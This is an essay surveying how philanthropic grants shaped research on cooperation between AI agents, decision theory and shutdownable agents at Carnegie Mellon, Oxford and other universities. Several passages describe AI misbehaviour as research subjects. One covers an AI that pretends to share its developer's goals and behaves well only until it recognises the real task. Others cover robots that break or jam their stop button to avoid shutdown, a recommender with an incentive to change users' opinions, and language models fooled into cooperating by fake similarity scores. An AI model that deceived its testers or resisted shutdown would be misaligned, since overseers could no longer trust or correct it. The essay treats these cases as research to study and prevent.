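Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that copying programs cooperate with programs that look for proofs, like those in Critch's theorem. In the simplest case, the proof-seeking program looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. This is easy to prove about a copying program, which either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's move. The proof-seeking program finds the proof and cooperates, so the copying program cooperates too. The two programs can therefore cooperate even if their programmers never talked to each other and chose different methods.

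The problem is much harder with three players. Suppose each program has a 90% chance of simulating both of the others. Each run then starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the process has only a one in nine chance of ever stopping. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The programs then all stop simulating at the same level, as if they were playing a repeated game with the same small chance of ending after every round.

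With shared random numbers, programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the worst payoff the others could force on that player. If every program uses private random numbers, they can't always do so. For example, Alice might defect occasionally in a three-player game where the other two can punish her only by acting together. Their programs simulate different imaginary games, so one may see Alice defect and start punishing her while the other sees everyone cooperating. Alice can get away with rare defections because the other two are unlikely to catch her at the same time. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* works out which outcomes are still possible, but the conditions are complicated, and some questions remain open even for two players.

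Oesterheld has mixed feelings about results that allow so many outcomes, because many of the outcomes are bad. In the prisoner's dilemma above, one player can cooperate every time while the other cooperates only 60% of the time, which gives the first player 1.8 and the second 3.8. The first player accepts this because the second player's program would always defect if she submitted anything else, leaving her with at most 1. Being able to read each other's code makes cooperation possible, but it doesn't determine which kind of cooperation the players choose.

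*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), by Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies games in which only one player can simulate the other, and must pay to do so. For example, an investor can trust an AI agent or walk away with nothing. If she trusts it and it is honest, each of them gains 50. If it cheats, it gains 100 and she loses 100. The agent would cheat, so she walks away. If she can pay 5 to simulate the agent before deciding, then in equilibrium she does so half the time, and the agent cheats 5% of the time. She gets 42.5 on average and the agent gets 50, so both gain from her ability to simulate it. If a simulation cost only 1, the agent would cheat 1% of the time.

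The three also proved that the option to simulate makes most games of this kind easier to solve. But they found games in which the option leaves both players worse off, so making an agent easier to predict isn't always a good idea.

### Programs that forget

A developer can run the same program many times and erase its memory after each run. The program then has imperfect recall, because it has no record of what it did earlier or how often it has already run. The Sleeping Beauty problem describes this situation, which is common for software.

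Suppose a developer runs a program twice, and each time it presses button A or button B. The total payoff is 3 for two As, 1 for two Bs, and 0 for one of each. The program can't tell which run it is in, so it has to use the same strategy both times. The best strategy is to always press A. But if the program always presses B, causal decision theory gives it no reason to change. The other run presses B whatever this one does, so pressing A would lower the payoff from 1 to 0. Evidential decision theory recommends A, because if this run presses A, the other one almost certainly does too.

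In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), Emanuel Tewolde, Oesterheld, Conitzer and Paul Goldberg asked how hard such strategies are to find. They turned each game into a formula whose value is the program's average payoff. If the program presses A with probability *x*, the formula for the two buttons is 3*x*² + (1 − *x*)². Its graph has a peak of height 3 at *x* = 1 and a peak of height 1 at *x* = 0, with a valley between them.

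Finding the highest peak is NP-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No algorithm can always solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) unless P equals NP, which is an open question. Tewolde and his co-authors proved that finding a strategy that satisfies evidential decision theory is also NP-hard, at least when the agent uses the version of Sleeping Beauty's beliefs that best suits the theory.

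Strategies that satisfy causal decision theory, with beliefs of the "one third" kind, correspond to points where no small step leads uphill. Finding one is complete for a class called CLS (continuous local search), which means it is at least as hard as any other problem in the class. Problems in CLS always have a solution, and a computer can look for it by repeatedly taking small steps that improve the result. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for all of CLS, but researchers generally think its problems are easier than NP-hard ones. A causal decision theorist therefore has the easier search, but may get stuck on the lower peak and keep pressing B.

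A 2024 sequel extended the analysis to games with several forgetful players, which may have no Nash equilibrium. Some questions about these games belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, where a typical question is whether one player has a move that works against every reply. Such questions are probably harder than those in NP, because even checking a proposed move means considering all the replies.

The lab then studied how much a player loses by forgetting. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) compares a player's best payoff with and without memory. If the program with two buttons had to press each button once, its best strategy without memory would be to toss a coin in each run, which would succeed half the time. With memory it would always succeed, doubling its payoff. In other games the gain has no upper limit.

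### Learning to cooperate with a copy

Most theories of learning don't teach a machine to cooperate with its copy. A common approach is to minimise regret, the gap between what the machine earned and what it would have earned by choosing differently while everything else stayed the same. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a machine that cooperates with its copy gets 3. It calculates that it would have got 5 by defecting, so it learns to defect. Its copy does the same, and both end up with 1.

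*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Oesterheld, Conitzer and Abram Demski of MIRI, describes an agent that chooses by testing hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts its reward. The agent has to repeatedly test every hypothesis it can compute efficiently and follow those whose predicted rewards it actually receives. When the agent plays against a copy of itself, a hypothesis that predicts 5 for defecting fails, because the copy defects too and the agent gets 1, while one that predicts 3 for cooperating proves correct. Like MIRI's logical induction, the theory does not assume that an agent knows every mathematical truth.

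Oesterheld told AXRP (2023) that part of the motive was to find a theory under which cooperating with a copy is rational. The theory permits such cooperation but doesn't guarantee it. Two different agents that meet the theory's standards can settle on any of many outcomes, some of them bad.

Real opponents are more often similar than identical. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, by Oesterheld, Conitzer and three others, players see a measure of how different their programs are, but not the code. Under fairly strict conditions, this is better than seeing the full code because it removes many of the bad equilibria.

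One of its surprising results is that two players can cooperate fully even when the measure of difference is very noisy, as long as the noise is spread evenly between zero and some limit. Suppose each player can either take $1 or give the other $3, and the measure adds between 0 and 100 points of noise to the true difference. Each player cooperates if the reading is at most 100. Two identical players always cooperate, because their true difference is zero and the reading can't exceed 100.

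If one of them lowers her cut-off to 90, the true difference becomes 10 and readings fall between 10 and 110. She cooperates 80% of the time and the other player 90%. On average, she takes an extra 20 cents but loses 30 cents in gifts. Multiplying the noise and the cut-offs by a thousand changes none of these percentages. But the result depends on the shape of the noise near the cut-off, and even a tiny amount of bell-shaped noise can make both players defect at least half the time.

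Oesterheld and his co-authors also trained neural networks to play such games. Networks that started from random settings learned to defect, because a network gains nothing by rewarding similarity until its opponent does so too. To avoid this, the researchers first trained each network to cooperate with copies of itself and to do well against random opponents. When the networks then trained against each other, they still cooperated, but less than at the start.

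### From theorems to language models

The lab's newer work tests language models. *A Dataset of Questions on Decision-Theoretic Reasoning in Newcomb-like Problems* (2024), by Oesterheld, Cooper and three colleagues, contains some questions with answers that experts agree on and others about which decision theory the model prefers. Models that did better on the first kind tended to favour evidential decision theory on the second. Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same pattern in its own tests in 2026.

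Kundu and colleagues put nine language models in a prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Without this information, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine cooperated more as the score rose, and always cooperated once it reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at a score of 80%, but cooperated less as the score rose further and always defected at the highest scores.

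The paper explains the majority's behaviour with a formula very similar to the one for copying programs. It treats the similarity score *b* as the chance that when one player changes strategy, the other makes the same change. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects slightly more often gains about 2 per extra defection and loses about 3*b*, so cooperation is stable if *b* is at least two thirds. A copying program repeats its opponent's move with probability 1 − *p*, and requiring that probability to be at least two thirds gives the same limit of one third on *p*.

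The models' reasoning supports this explanation to some extent. A second AI system read their reasoning and found that they mostly cooperated because they expected to benefit, and rarely out of concern for total welfare. But the experiments suggest that some models are easy to fool. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even when the similarity scores were random noise. A defector could get such a model to cooperate by showing it a high score.

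The effect was also much weaker with more than two players. Even so, similarity scores were among the three most effective methods the lab's researchers had tested for getting language models to cooperate. *CoopEval* (2026) sets out to compare such methods in a range of social dilemmas.

### What was new after the grants?

| Subject | Before the lab | Since the lab opened |
|---|---|---|
| Games between programs | Copying programs for two players | Compatibility with proof-based programs; three or more players; simulation at a price |
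| Safe Pareto improvements | The basic theory | Further work by a visiting scholar |
| Forgetting and self-locating belief | Conitzer's philosophical papers | Proofs about how hard good strategies are to find, and what memory is worth |
| Decision theory | The argument about the two boxes | A theory of learning; questions for language models |
| Similar agents | Oesterheld's early work on cooperation at a distance | Equilibria based on similarity; experiments with neural networks and language models |

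Every row has an entry in its middle column, so the grants can't explain why FOCAL took up these subjects. Some of the work in the last column had probably also begun before the money could have had much effect. Oesterheld finished his note on compatibility in November 2022, soon after Conitzer's move.

By October 2023 the lab had grown to one postdoc and five doctoral students. Tewolde came to Carnegie Mellon for his doctorate with an interest in complexity theory and learning in games. He is the first author of the 2023 paper on forgetful programs and one of two lead authors on the similarity experiments. Nathaniel Sauerberg was a visiting scholar at FOCAL. The Center on Long-Term Risk's fund had paid for his teaching buy-out. He was still working on safe Pareto improvements in March 2026, when he gave a seminar on them (Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026)).

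The research on forgetting is the best evidence that extra people made a problem tractable. By 2015 Conitzer already knew both the philosophy of Sleeping Beauty and the mathematics of hard problems, but the first of these complexity results came out eight years later, with a new student, Tewolde, as first author. Conitzer is well known and might have attracted Tewolde without a Swiss donor, but it would have been harder to persuade ordinary funders to support his subject. Oesterheld says most game theorists find games between programs a strange thing to study, because people can't read each other's source code.

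The biggest change of method was the move to experiments on language models. The grants paid for some of these experiments, but nobody could have done them in 2019, when the available models were too weak to reason about such games. Many researchers without these grants also turned to language models in the same years, so better models probably explain the change more than the grants do.

Philanthropy may have mattered more before the lab existed. Donors were already paying for Oesterheld's work on cooperation between similar agents before he started his doctorate under Conitzer at Duke. He worked for the Foundational Research Institute, the charity that became the Center on Long-Term Risk, and in 2017 he wrote a long paper for it about cooperating with similar agents too far away to ever communicate with.

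## What did grants to Oxford buy, and what outlasted them?

Oxford received far more philanthropic money than Carnegie Mellon. Open Philanthropy alone committed about $38 million to two philosophy-based institutes there, more than twice its direct grants to Russell's centre at Berkeley. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) studied humanity's long-term prospects, and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) studied how people can do the most good. Agent foundations was a small part of the work at both institutes, which have since closed, but researchers at each worked on machines that accept being switched off. Oxford's computer scientists and engineers did related work with quite different funding.

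### FHI before the large grants

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with money from James Martin, a wealthy writer on computing. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, about 60% of FHI's money until 2016 came from Martin's school at Oxford, 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. In the early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills.

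In 2010 the mathematician Stuart Armstrong wrote a report on "utility indifference", a way of adjusting an agent's goals so that it has no incentive to cause or prevent some event. FHI hired him to work on AI safety in 2011, and he later co-wrote *Corrigibility* with MIRI's researchers. In 2016 he and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which FHI lists among its key papers.

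Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 1 point a day for fetching boxes from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains on half of all days. If the robot is outside when it rains, a person stops it and brings it in, and it earns nothing that day. A robot that averages its experience finds that going outside earns only 0.5 points a day, so it learns to stay indoors. It might also learn to break the stop button.

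Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's own choices. Whether interruptions distort what the robot learns depends on its learning rule. A standard rule called Sarsa rates going outside by what the robot actually did next, including the times someone forced it to come in, so it arrives at 0.5. Another rule, Q-learning, uses the best thing the robot could have done next. In the rain it could have gone on fetching boxes, so Q-learning rates going outside at 1. The robot keeps going out and has no incentive to break the button. The paper proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, and that a small change to Sarsa makes it so too.

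To learn what it could have earned, the robot must sometimes continue without interruption and sometimes try actions at random. Suppose that on its *n*th visit to a situation, the operator interrupts with probability 1 − 1/√*n*, and the robot tries a random action with probability 1/√*n*. By the 10,000th visit, the operator interrupts 99% of the time. The chance of an uninterrupted random action on the *n*th visit is 1/√*n* × 1/√*n* = 1/*n*. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so the robot eventually tries every action as often as it needs to.

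But that sum grows so slowly that the robot would average only about 14 uninterrupted experiments in its first million visits. The operator would also sometimes have to let it continue when stopping it seemed wise. This is a weak guarantee for a dangerous machine, and it gives the robot no reason to repair a broken button. The robot in the off-switch game has a better reason to defer, because it thinks the person may know something it doesn't.

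"Safely Interruptible Agents" appeared in 2016, before Open Philanthropy made its first grant for FHI's work on AI in March 2017. Armstrong already worked at FHI and Orseau at DeepMind, and Q-learning had existed since 1989. FHI's researchers had also won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute in 2015.

### Why £13.3 million didn't save FHI

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) explains the first of the large grants, worth £1,620,452. FHI wanted £1 million of it for reserves, because it relied on irregular academic grants and couldn't promise people jobs until the money arrived. Open Philanthropy worried that FHI's junior researchers had little supervision, much as its advisers had worried about MIRI. It also thought extra money might achieve less than the first few grants had, since Bostrom did much of FHI's best work and his time was already paid for. Nick Beckstead,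 who investigated the grant, had been a researcher at FHI.

In July 2018 Open Philanthropy offered the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) up to £13.4 million over three years. That was about £4.5 million a year, compared with the £1 million or so a year that FHI was spending in early 2017. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) called it the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Only £6 million was committed up front, and the rest was for recruiting staff. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*, the largest shares were for a training programme for young researchers, biosecurity and the governance of AI. Mathematical work on agents could benefit from the grant but was not one of the funder's priorities.

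| Date | Institute | Donor and route | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | FHI | Open Philanthropy | $1,995,425 | Reserves and junior staff |
| February 2018 | GPI | Open Philanthropy | $3,112,969 | Early-career researchers, over five years |
| July 2018 | FHI | Open Philanthropy | $12,250,810 | AI, biosecurity and long-term strategy |
| After July 2018 | FHI | Open Philanthropy | $939,263 | New doctoral positions |
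| After July 2018 | FHI | Open Philanthropy | $1,586,224 | Research Scholars Programme |
| April 2020 | GPI | Open Philanthropy | $3,298,715 | More early-career researchers |
| Late 2020 | FHI | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $248,000 | Research Scholars Programme |
| Early 2021 | FHI | Survival and Flourishing Fund, through BERI | $495,000 | BERI's work with FHI |
| Early 2021 | FHI | Survival and Flourishing Fund, through BERI | $270,000 | Centre for the Governance of AI |
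| 2021 | FHI | Open Philanthropy | $3,121,861 | Research Scholars Programme, over two years |
| June 2021 | GPI | Open Philanthropy | $3,333,997 | General support, over four years |
| August 2022 | GPI | Open Philanthropy | $2,296,001 | General support, over two years |
| February 2023 | GPI | Open Philanthropy, through Effective Ventures | $2,506,291 | Operating costs |
| October 2023 | GPI | Open Philanthropy, partly through Effective Ventures | $3,078,461 | Operating costs |

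FHI grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic, but the philosophy faculty controlled its hiring. The faculty had little administrative capacity for recruitment, and from 2020 it stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. A large part of the £13.3 million therefore remained unspent. Sandberg recalls that one small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

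FHI clearly didn't close for lack of money. The faculty's reasons for turning against it are harder to establish, because nearly all the detail comes from FHI's own people. Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and FHI's closing statement mentions "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Oxford called the closure a difficult decision but offered little explanation. Sandberg also admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages.

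Donors avoided some of these obstacles by sending money through outside organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund sent $495,000 through BERI, which could hire people and buy things for FHI without the faculty's help. Open Philanthropy paid $400,000 towards FHI's administration through the charity Effective Ventures. But a charity can't appoint anyone to a university post. FHI's largest team, the Centre for the Governance of AI, left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions.

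The extra money had little visible effect on agent foundations. Armstrong's theorem came before it, and in one of FHI's most influential later publications, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler questioned the subject. He argued that people could get most of the benefits of very capable AI from many specialised services, few of which would need to be agents with long-term goals.

### What GPI's posts made possible

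Open Philanthropy gave GPI six grants worth $17.6 million. According to Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute*, the first was to help hire three early-career researchers. Open Philanthropy intended the second to fund more such posts in philosophy or economics. Neither grant was tied to a particular problem for the new researchers to solve. They mostly wrote about ethics, economics and the long-term future, but a few of GPI's papers were agent foundations research, though not labelled as such.

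*The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021) is one of them. Its authors included William MacAskill of GPI, as well as Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein. The paper considers an altruist who faces a Newcomb-like problem and isn't sure which decision theory is right. Suppose she is 90% confident in causal decision theory, which implies that taking both boxes will save five more lives, and 10% confident in evidential decision theory, which implies that taking one box will save five more. If she weights the stakes by her confidence, the expected gain is 4.5 lives for taking both boxes and 0.5 for taking one.

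Now suppose the universe contains 100 people who reason as she does and face the same choice. Under evidential decision theory, her choice is evidence about what all of them do, so 500 lives are at stake. Under causal decision theory, only five lives are at stake, because she can't affect what the others do. Weighted by her credence in each theory, the stakes are now 50 lives in favor of taking one box and 4.5 against, so she should take one box even though she thinks causal decision theory is probably right. A critic can reply that it makes no sense to weigh the stakes of rival theories against each other, and that she should follow the theory she finds most likely.

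GPI's economists also studied imperfect recall, the subject of work on forgetful programs by Conitzer, who has a part-time post at Oxford. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (2024), Eric Chen, Alexis Ghersengorin and Sami Petersen asked how a developer can test an AI system that may only be pretending to share the developer's goals. A system that is pretending will behave well until the real task if it can recognise tests. But if the developer erases its memory each time and makes the tests look real, it has to behave the same way in the tests and the real task.

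Suppose there are nine tests before the real task, and the developer scraps the system if it misbehaves in any of them. If it misbehaves with probability *q* each time, its chance of passing every test and then doing harm is (1 − *q*)⁹*q*. This chance is highest when *q* is 10%, at 3.9%. With 99 tests, the maximum falls to about 0.4%. It is hard to make the tests convincing, since a capable system may notice small differences from the real task.

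### Thornley's theorems on shutdown

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher with a research post at GPI, had worked on population ethics. Some theories in that field allow gaps, where neither of two outcomes is better, but they aren't equally good. Thornley thought machines with gaps in their preferences might be safer.

An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them. Consider a robot that collects coins and may be shut down early with 2 coins or late with 10. If it prefers the late shutdown, it has a reason to block the shutdown button, and if it prefers the early one, it has a reason to get someone to press it. Indifference would remove both reasons, but a small change in the number of coins breaks it. If the robot is indifferent between stopping early with 2 coins and stopping late with 10, it will prefer stopping early with 3 coins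 to stopping late with 10, so one extra coin is enough to make it seek an early shutdown.

*The Shutdown Problem: An AI Engineering Puzzle for Decision Theorists* (2024) makes the difficulty precise in three theorems. Agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. More patient agents will give up more. Suppose a robot will earn one coin a day forever unless someone shuts it down. If each day's delay halves a coin's value to the robot, all its future coins are together worth 1 coin now. If each day's delay reduces the value by only 1%, they are worth 99, so the more patient robot would give up far more to stay on.

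Thornley's solution is to give the agent preferences only between runs of the same length. Suppose the robot can leave the button alone or spend one coin on jamming it:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Coins if early | Coins if late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Jam the button | 5% | 1 | 9 | 8.6 |

An ordinary robot jams the button because 8.6 is more than 6. Thornley's robot compares outcomes only when shutdown comes at the same time, early or late. Jamming leaves it a coin worse off in both cases, so it leaves the button alone. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proves that an agent with such preferences, if it meets certain other conditions, will maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of run is.

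The argument assumes that Thornley's robot always has to give something up to resist shutdown. If it could jam the shutdown button without giving anything up, it would have no reason either to do so or to refrain. The robot may also take too little care to avoid accidents that would end its run, because it would not sacrifice anything to make them less likely.

Thornley and four colleagues also tried to train agents of this kind in small grid worlds. They lowered an agent's reward each time it chose a run length it had already chosen. The agents learned to vary their run lengths while still collecting coins efficiently, but a grid world is a much easier test than training a large language model.

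This is the best evidence at Oxford that philanthropy led to new theory. GPI's general funds paid for posts like Thornley's, and nobody had to promise results on shutdown to get one. But GPI doesn't deserve all the credit. In 2023 Thornley also held a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a charity in San Francisco that brought in philosophers to work on AI. He applied technical tools from his own field to a problem from *Corrigibility*, which Armstrong had helped write at FHI eight years earlier.

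The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025 and gave no reason in its closing statement. A lack of funding could have been the cause. Good Ventures lists a four-year grant that Open Philanthropy made to GPI in June 2021, which would have run out at about the time GPI closed, and the last Open Philanthropy grant listed is from October 2023. But a funder would also stop giving if the institute or the university had already decided on the closure for another reason, so the dates don't show whether GPI closed for lack of money.

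### Diagrams of an agent's incentives

While GPI's philosophers worked on preferences, a group of Oxford doctoral students worked on predicting an agent's incentives from a diagram. In *Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective* (2021), Ryan Carey of Oxford, Tom Everitt of DeepMind and three colleagues used causal influence diagrams, which show what an agent can observe, what it decides and what it tries to maximise, with arrows from causes to effects.

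Take a system that recommends posts and tries to maximise clicks:

**User's opinions → system's profile of the user → posts shown → later opinions → clicks**

Another arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks, and another from the user's original opinions to the later ones. Carey and his colleagues proved that such a diagram allows the system to gain by influencing something if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the system's decision through that thing to the system's goal. Here a chain leads from the posts through the user's later opinions to the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change the user's mind.

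For example, suppose moderate posts get 10 clicks. Extreme posts get 6 from moderate users and 14 from extreme users, and they make 80% of moderate users extreme. Showing extreme posts to moderate users then gets 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 14 = 12.4 clicks on average, so the system shows them. If extreme posts changed only 10% of moderate users, they would average 6.8 clicks and the system would show moderate posts. The diagram has no numbers, so it shows only that the incentive is possible.

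The designers can remove the incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks they would expect from the user's original profile. Extreme posts now score 6 and moderate posts 10, whatever happens to the user's opinions later. This removes the arrow from later opinions to the goal, which breaks the chain. The system may still change people's opinions by accident, but doing so no longer raises its score.

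Carey had worked at FHI, and Everitt and most of the other authors were at DeepMind, so FHI's donors probably paid for some of this work and Google for much of the rest. Two other Oxford students, Lewis Hammond and James Fox, had government studentships. In *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021), they extended the approach to games with several decision-makers and acknowledged support from the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Their supervisors included Michael Wooldridge, who had studied interacting agents for decades. Evidently, an Oxford computer scientist could take up this subject without a grant from a safety philanthropist.

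A fourth student, Joar Skalse, asked when a machine can trust the goals it infers from someone's behaviour. Sandberg's history includes a photograph of Skalse at an AI safety discussion at FHI in January 2018. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and the computer scientist Alessandro Abate worked out which mistaken assumptions about people are harmless when a machine infers their goals.

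Misjudging how erratic someone is can be harmless. Suppose a woman chooses coffee over tea 88% of the time, and her choices fit a common model of noisy choice. An observer who thinks she is fairly consistent will infer a small preference for coffee, and one who thinks she is very erratic will infer a large one. In the simplest case, the mistake multiplies all her inferred preferences by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged, so a machine that serves the inferred goal still does what she wants. A mistake about her patience is much worse. If she takes £100 now over £120 next year, an observer who thinks she doesn't mind waiting will conclude that she would rather have less money.

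Open Philanthropy gave FHI $939,263 for new doctoral positions but named no students in its announcement. FHI's scholarships went to students in subjects including law, medicine and zoology, so only some of that money could have supported work on agents.

### One postdoc for the Foerster Lab

The Cooperative AI Foundation made a much smaller grant to Oxford, and its effect is easier to trace. The foundation gave Jakob Foerster £166,370 between 2021 and 2023 to help establish the Foerster Lab for AI Research, which studies how learning machines behave when others are learning too. The money paid for the lab's first postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt, which the foundation says helped the lab "to scale faster".

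Foerster had already worked on the subject. In a 2018 paper, he and his colleagues designed a learner that accounts for how its own behaviour will change what its opponent learns next. Two such learners came to play tit for tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, whereas ordinary learners usually ended up defecting.

Schroeder de Witt co-wrote the lab's *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), whose method looks further ahead by treating each complete game as a single move in a longer game. The aim of the longer game is to influence how the opponent learns. The method found a known form of extortion that nobody had programmed in. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual defection gives each player 1, and an extortioner can ensure that its gain above that amount is always three times its opponent's. The opponent does best by always cooperating, which on average earns it about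 1.9 and the extortioner about 3.7. When two learners using this method played each other, however, they reached the outcome that was best for both.

The grant paid for Schroeder de Witt's time, and he went on to help write at least one paper. Without it, Foerster might still have hired a postdoc a little later with other money. But Schroeder de Witt stayed at Oxford and now runs his own group, which studies security among interacting AI agents, so a modest grant for one post may have had a more lasting effect at the university than the £13.3 million for FHI.

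### Where the people and the money went

Most of the theorists left the two institutes but kept working on their subjects. Armstrong co-founded a company, Aligned AI, and Thornley moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Hammond, whom the British government had supported as a student, joined the leadership of the Cooperative AI Foundation and now helps direct philanthropic money to others. Jan Kulveit, another former FHI researcher, leads a group in Prague that studies systems of many interacting agents. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.35 million for the group and a pledge to match up to $228,000 from other donors.

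Others continued the institutes' broader work. Bostrom set up the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, for which the fund recommended $170,000 in 2024 and $60,000 in 2025. MacAskill went to Forethought, a research charity, and Toby Ord of FHI joined Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. The Parfit Memorial Lecture, which GPI used to host, now appears in the annual report of the Uehiro Oxford Institute (2026), a centre for practical ethics.

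The fund's own Oxford grants have moved to AI governance. In 2025 it recommended $311,000 for the AI Governance Initiative. Between 2022 and 2026 it recommended about $2.4 million for the Oxford China Policy Lab, plus up to $445,000 in matching pledges, all through BERI. That is more than twice what it had recommended for FHI and its governance centre together. In 2026 alone it recommended almost $1.4 million for the policy lab before matching, and its list for that year contains no grant for the mathematics of agents at Oxford.

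## What did open calls and small grants lead other academics to study?

Academics outside Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford rarely got enough philanthropic money to start a centre. Instead, they answered open calls for proposals or asked a fund to pay for a doctoral student or a year without teaching. These grants paid for a good deal of work on learning machines and language models, but much less on decision theory.

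### The 2015 call

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held an AI conference in Puerto Rico. Elon Musk then promised the institute $10 million, and it invited proposals for the first $6 million. Nearly 300 applicants responded.

According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the funder's programme officer Howie Lempel read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. Open Philanthropy's representatives attended the panel's final meeting in June and focused on the proposals that might depend on its money. Open Philanthropy then added $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel ranked among the strongest. The 37 winning projects received an average of about $194,000.

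The extra money also got around the requirement that Musk's gift be distributed at $2 million a year for three years. Applicants could ask for one, two or three years of support, so a one-year project costing $150,000 would have used first-year money and left $150,000 unallocated in each of the next two years.

Only a few winners worked on anything close to agent foundations. Fallenstein won a grant at MIRI to study how to keep a superintelligent system's interests aligned with human values. Stuart Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano led projects on how machines could learn what people value. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon won a grant to make AI systems explain their decisions, which has little to do with later research there on games between programs. Other winners worked on the economic effects of AI, autonomous weapons and policy.

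Open Philanthropy was pleased with this variety because it thought nobody could yet know which research would matter, but it was less happy with some of the rules. Finalists heard that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and several applicants considered withdrawing. Open Philanthropy suspected that tight budgets had driven away some strong proposals from leading institutions, and that this partly explained why deep learning was under-represented. A theorist can do more with $100,000 than a laboratory that needs computers, so the advice may have unintentionally favoured theory slightly.

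Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some winners could have found money elsewhere, but doubted that most could. This didn't worry it much because it also wanted talented academics to feel that applying for AI safety funding was worth their time, a benefit that didn't depend on any particular project.

### Where the Cooperative AI Foundation's money went

The Cooperative AI Foundation had published 12 research grants by December 2024 and described five more in July 2025. The 17 grants total about $3.7 million, or a quarter of the foundation's original $15 million, at exchange rates of $1.30 to the pound, $1.10 to the euro and ten Swedish kronor to the dollar.

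| Subject | First 12 grants | Next five | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and game theory | $624,000 | None | 17% |
| Social choice (voting and fair compromise) | $233,000 | None | 6% |
| Multi-agent learning | $693,000 | $151,000 | 23% |
| Human judgement and negotiation | $500,000 | $214,000 | 19% |
| Language models and measuring what AI systems do | $1,091,000 | $161,000 | 34% |
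| International security | None | $37,000 | 1% |

Some grants fit more than one row. For example, Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes at Harvard received $140,000 to study games in which a leader commits to a strategy and the other players respond. They planned to work on both theory and learning algorithms, and the table lists the project under multi-agent learning. Moving it to decision and game theory would raise that row's share to 21%.

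Excluding the $500,000 for FOCAL, the laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, changes the figures much more. Decision and game theory would then have only one grant, of $123,682, which is less than 4% of the remaining money. The later figures are incomplete because the foundation had not yet described four other grants it made in 2025.

Joseph Halpern at Cornell received $123,682 for 2023 to 2025 to develop a definition of intention that machines could use when they cooperate. He had been working on this since at least 2018, when he and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed testing for intention by considering what someone would have done if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

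Suppose a woman drives to a shop for milk. The milk is worth 5 to her and the drive is worth -2, so going is worth 3 and staying at home is worth 0. If she had been certain to get the milk either way, staying at home would have been worth 5 and going only 3, so she would have stayed. She therefore intended to get milk. Her car also woke a neighbour, but she would still have gone if he had been certain to wake up anyway, so she didn't intend to wake him.

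Halpern's new project was to define intention for groups as well. This is harder because what each member intends depends on what she thinks the others intend and will do. He also planned to study how agents could signal their intentions and reward or punish each other for the reliability of those signals. The foundation paid him to extend an idea he already had, so the grant didn't create his interest. Kleiman-Weiner, by then at the University of Washington, got more than twice as much, $293,574, to study how norms of cooperation emerge among self-interested AI agents, including language models.

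Ariel Procaccia's $233,264 project at Harvard is also theoretical. He asked how a machine should act for a group of people whose preferences it has inferred from their behaviour. Adding up everyone's utility requires a common scale, which behaviour doesn't provide. Procaccia considered voting methods and Nash welfare, which multiplies the utilities together.

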